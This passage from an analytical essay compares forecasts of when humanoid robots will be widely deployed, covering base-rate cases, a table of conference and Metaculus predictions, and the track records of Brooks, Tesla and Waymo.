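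These cases can't establish a rule that having data, compute and algorithms leads to rapid growth. Even if all three cases had ended in quick, wide use, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, and in fact only language models did. People also choose the cases that suit them, so optimists about robots cite ChatGPT and sceptics cite self-driving cars. Failures are forgotten. Brooks recalls a forecast that air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, but they earned nothing that year.

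The cases suggest that wide use takes at least five years from the date when the inputs exist, but the range they give is too wide to be much help in planning a factory. If that date for robots was November 2024, when Zhu drew his triangle, wide use would come in 2030 if robots take as long as language models did, and in 2038 or later if they take as long as cars.

Earlier technologies also developed without the help of today's AI. When a reader suggested to Brooks that generative AI was shortening the cycle, he replied that people in every one of his examples had believed their time was different. He dismisses AI's effect on capability too quickly, because average success on the Ember-0 robot tasks doubled in two months when OpenAI released a better general model. His answer is more convincing for deployment, which still has to wait for permits, factories and customers.

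### Forecasts and the events they describe

Several speakers at the August 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing estimated how long large-scale deployment would take, as 刘佳 (2026) reports in *跑步只是入场券，机器人下一步拼什么？*. Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, has given a date for a "ChatGPT moment". Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, debated Lee about when AI systems and robots could keep themselves running and grow in number if every human died. Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions on the forecasting website Metaculus along with their production study. The Metaculus values in the table date from July 2026.

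| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xiaogang | a "ChatGPT moment" for robots | by the end of 2027 | AI company co-founder |
| Li Zhaoshi, MetaX | some factory jobs done to a standard of 8 out of 10 | possibly by 2029 | works for a chipmaker |
| Li Zhaoshi | large deployment in partly orderly factories | 2029 to 2031 | works for a chipmaker |
| Li Zhaoshi | large deployment across industry and homes | 2031 to 2034 | works for a chipmaker |
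| Liu Wei, Infineon | large deployment | possibly 2029 to 2031 | works for a chipmaker |
| Yang Yuxin, Black Sesame | large deployment with mature software | 2031 to 2034 | works for a chipmaker |
| Head of a humanoid company, cited by Brooks | robots in 10% of US households | by 2030 | sells humanoids |
| Metaculus | a $20,000 general-purpose robot that learns new tasks | 74% by 2030 | public forecasting site |
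| Metaculus | robotics companies worth over $100 billion | 4.49 before 2032 | public forecasting site |
| Metaculus | criteria met for wide use of robots in US homes | 3.77 before 2033 | public forecasting site |
| Lee | 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots | 10 to 20 years after a working prototype | journalist |
| Cotra | AI that can sustain itself without people | more likely than not within 10 years | AI evaluator |
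| Lee | the same | under 10% within 20 years; median 50 | journalist |
| Brooks | robot hands still far worse than human ones | beyond 2036 | runs a warehouse-robot company |

The forecast dates differ mostly because the forecasts are about different events, not because forecasters disagree about data, compute or algorithms. Li's three forecasts range from 2029 to 2034, though he presumably holds the same view of those inputs in all three. He expects robots in homes to take longer because homes bring ethical and safety problems and many rare situations.

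A forecast can also be less pessimistic than it sounds. Zhang Jianzhong, who heads the chipmaker Moore Threads, told the conference that robot foundation models were at least five years behind language models. A gap of exactly five years would put the robot models of August 2026 level with the language models of August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. A robot version of ChatGPT would then arrive in November 2027, which matches Wang's date. But Zhang said "at least", and he also noted that most VLAs have about 7 billion parameters, which puts them between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size. GPT-2 came out almost four years before ChatGPT, and GPT-3 about two and a half years before it. The same intervals, counted from August 2026, would put a robot version of ChatGPT between early 2029 and mid-2030.

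Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to build 100 million robots isn't pessimistic about factories either. Starting from the third-quarter rate of about 64,000 humanoids a year, makers would build about 130 million in ten years if output doubled every year, or 100 million in twenty years if it grew 35% a year. Lee is mainly uncertain about how long it will take to get a prototype that has most human abilities and doesn't break down after a week. His 10 to 20 years start from that prototype, and he gives no date for it, so his estimate can't be compared with Li's calendar years.

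Cotra and Lee do disagree about the same event. Cotra thinks that robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and she expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee thinks robot bodies, especially the hands, are far from good enough, and that experts' unwritten knowledge of how to run particular machines would be hard to replace. They disagree partly about the three inputs, since a fast-learning AI would need much less robot data, and partly about other factors, such as repair costs.

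Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich disagreed with Zhang about data at the same conference. Zhang wants more data, larger models and clusters of thousands of chips. Cheng thinks copying human movements will be hard to scale by orders of magnitude, so he has his robots learn the purpose of a task instead. One robot started learning in the morning and could slice bread by the evening. Cheng gave no date for large-scale deployment, and this one example is not much evidence that his method scales.

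The Metaculus figure of 74% depends heavily on what "general-purpose" means. Unitree already sells humanoids for less than $20,000, so the price is hardly in doubt, and Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors behind the forecast. A forecasting question closer to deployment is how the number of Americans working as labourers and movers will change from its 2025 level (Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*). A fall would be hard to attribute to robots, because recessions and conventional machines also cut such jobs.

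Financial interests push predicted dates in different directions. Zhang sells chips, so he gains if people believe robots need far more computing, even if that means a later breakthrough. Some robot makers have also played down their own products. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. The prediction for 10% of American households is the one most clearly at odds with other evidence. It implies about 13 million robots in one country by 2030, while Denain and Rivière think makers worldwide could clearly reach an output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030.

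### Track records

Brooks has published a scorecard of his 2018 predictions every January, which few forecasters do. He concludes that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, too optimistic. In many of them, he predicted only that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, and it holds even if the event never happens. A good score on these predictions is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

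He was wrong about one of his more important predictions. In 2018 he said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, but he hasn't counted it as meeting his description, because people help the cars remotely and the drop-off points are less flexible than a human driver's. At most about 4% of rides in California involve a remote-assistance stop, so most passengers already get something close to what he didn't expect before 2032.

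Brooks also underestimated Waymo's expansion. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he expected the company to reach ten cities that year and did not believe it could then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. It had 15 by the end of October and listed 15 more as next. It would still have to more than triple to reach 50 by the end of 2027, so his prediction will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

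Other sceptics have been wrong too. State of AI, an annual report on the industry, predicted that investment in humanoids would tail off because the robots weren't useful enough. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The report's later review says it was right that the robots weren't useful enough but wrong about investment. Forecasts about training could be wrong for the same reason, because investors can pay for larger runs long before customers want the robots.

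Tesla's targets have been much less reliable. In October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that its robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. By November the target had fallen to about 60. He also wanted the service to reach six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks found it operating in none of them.

Tesla must also have fallen well short of its target for Optimus, its humanoid robot. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 that year, though he was confident only of several thousand. Denain and Rivière estimate a worldwide total of roughly 16,000 humanoids. If Tesla had built 10,000, then after Unitree's 5,215 fewer than 800 would remain for AgiBot, UBTech and every other maker.

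Waymo has a better record. It launched in both cities it had promised for 2025, and in 2026 it opened in more than the five cities Brooks had listed. But Waymo also said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million".
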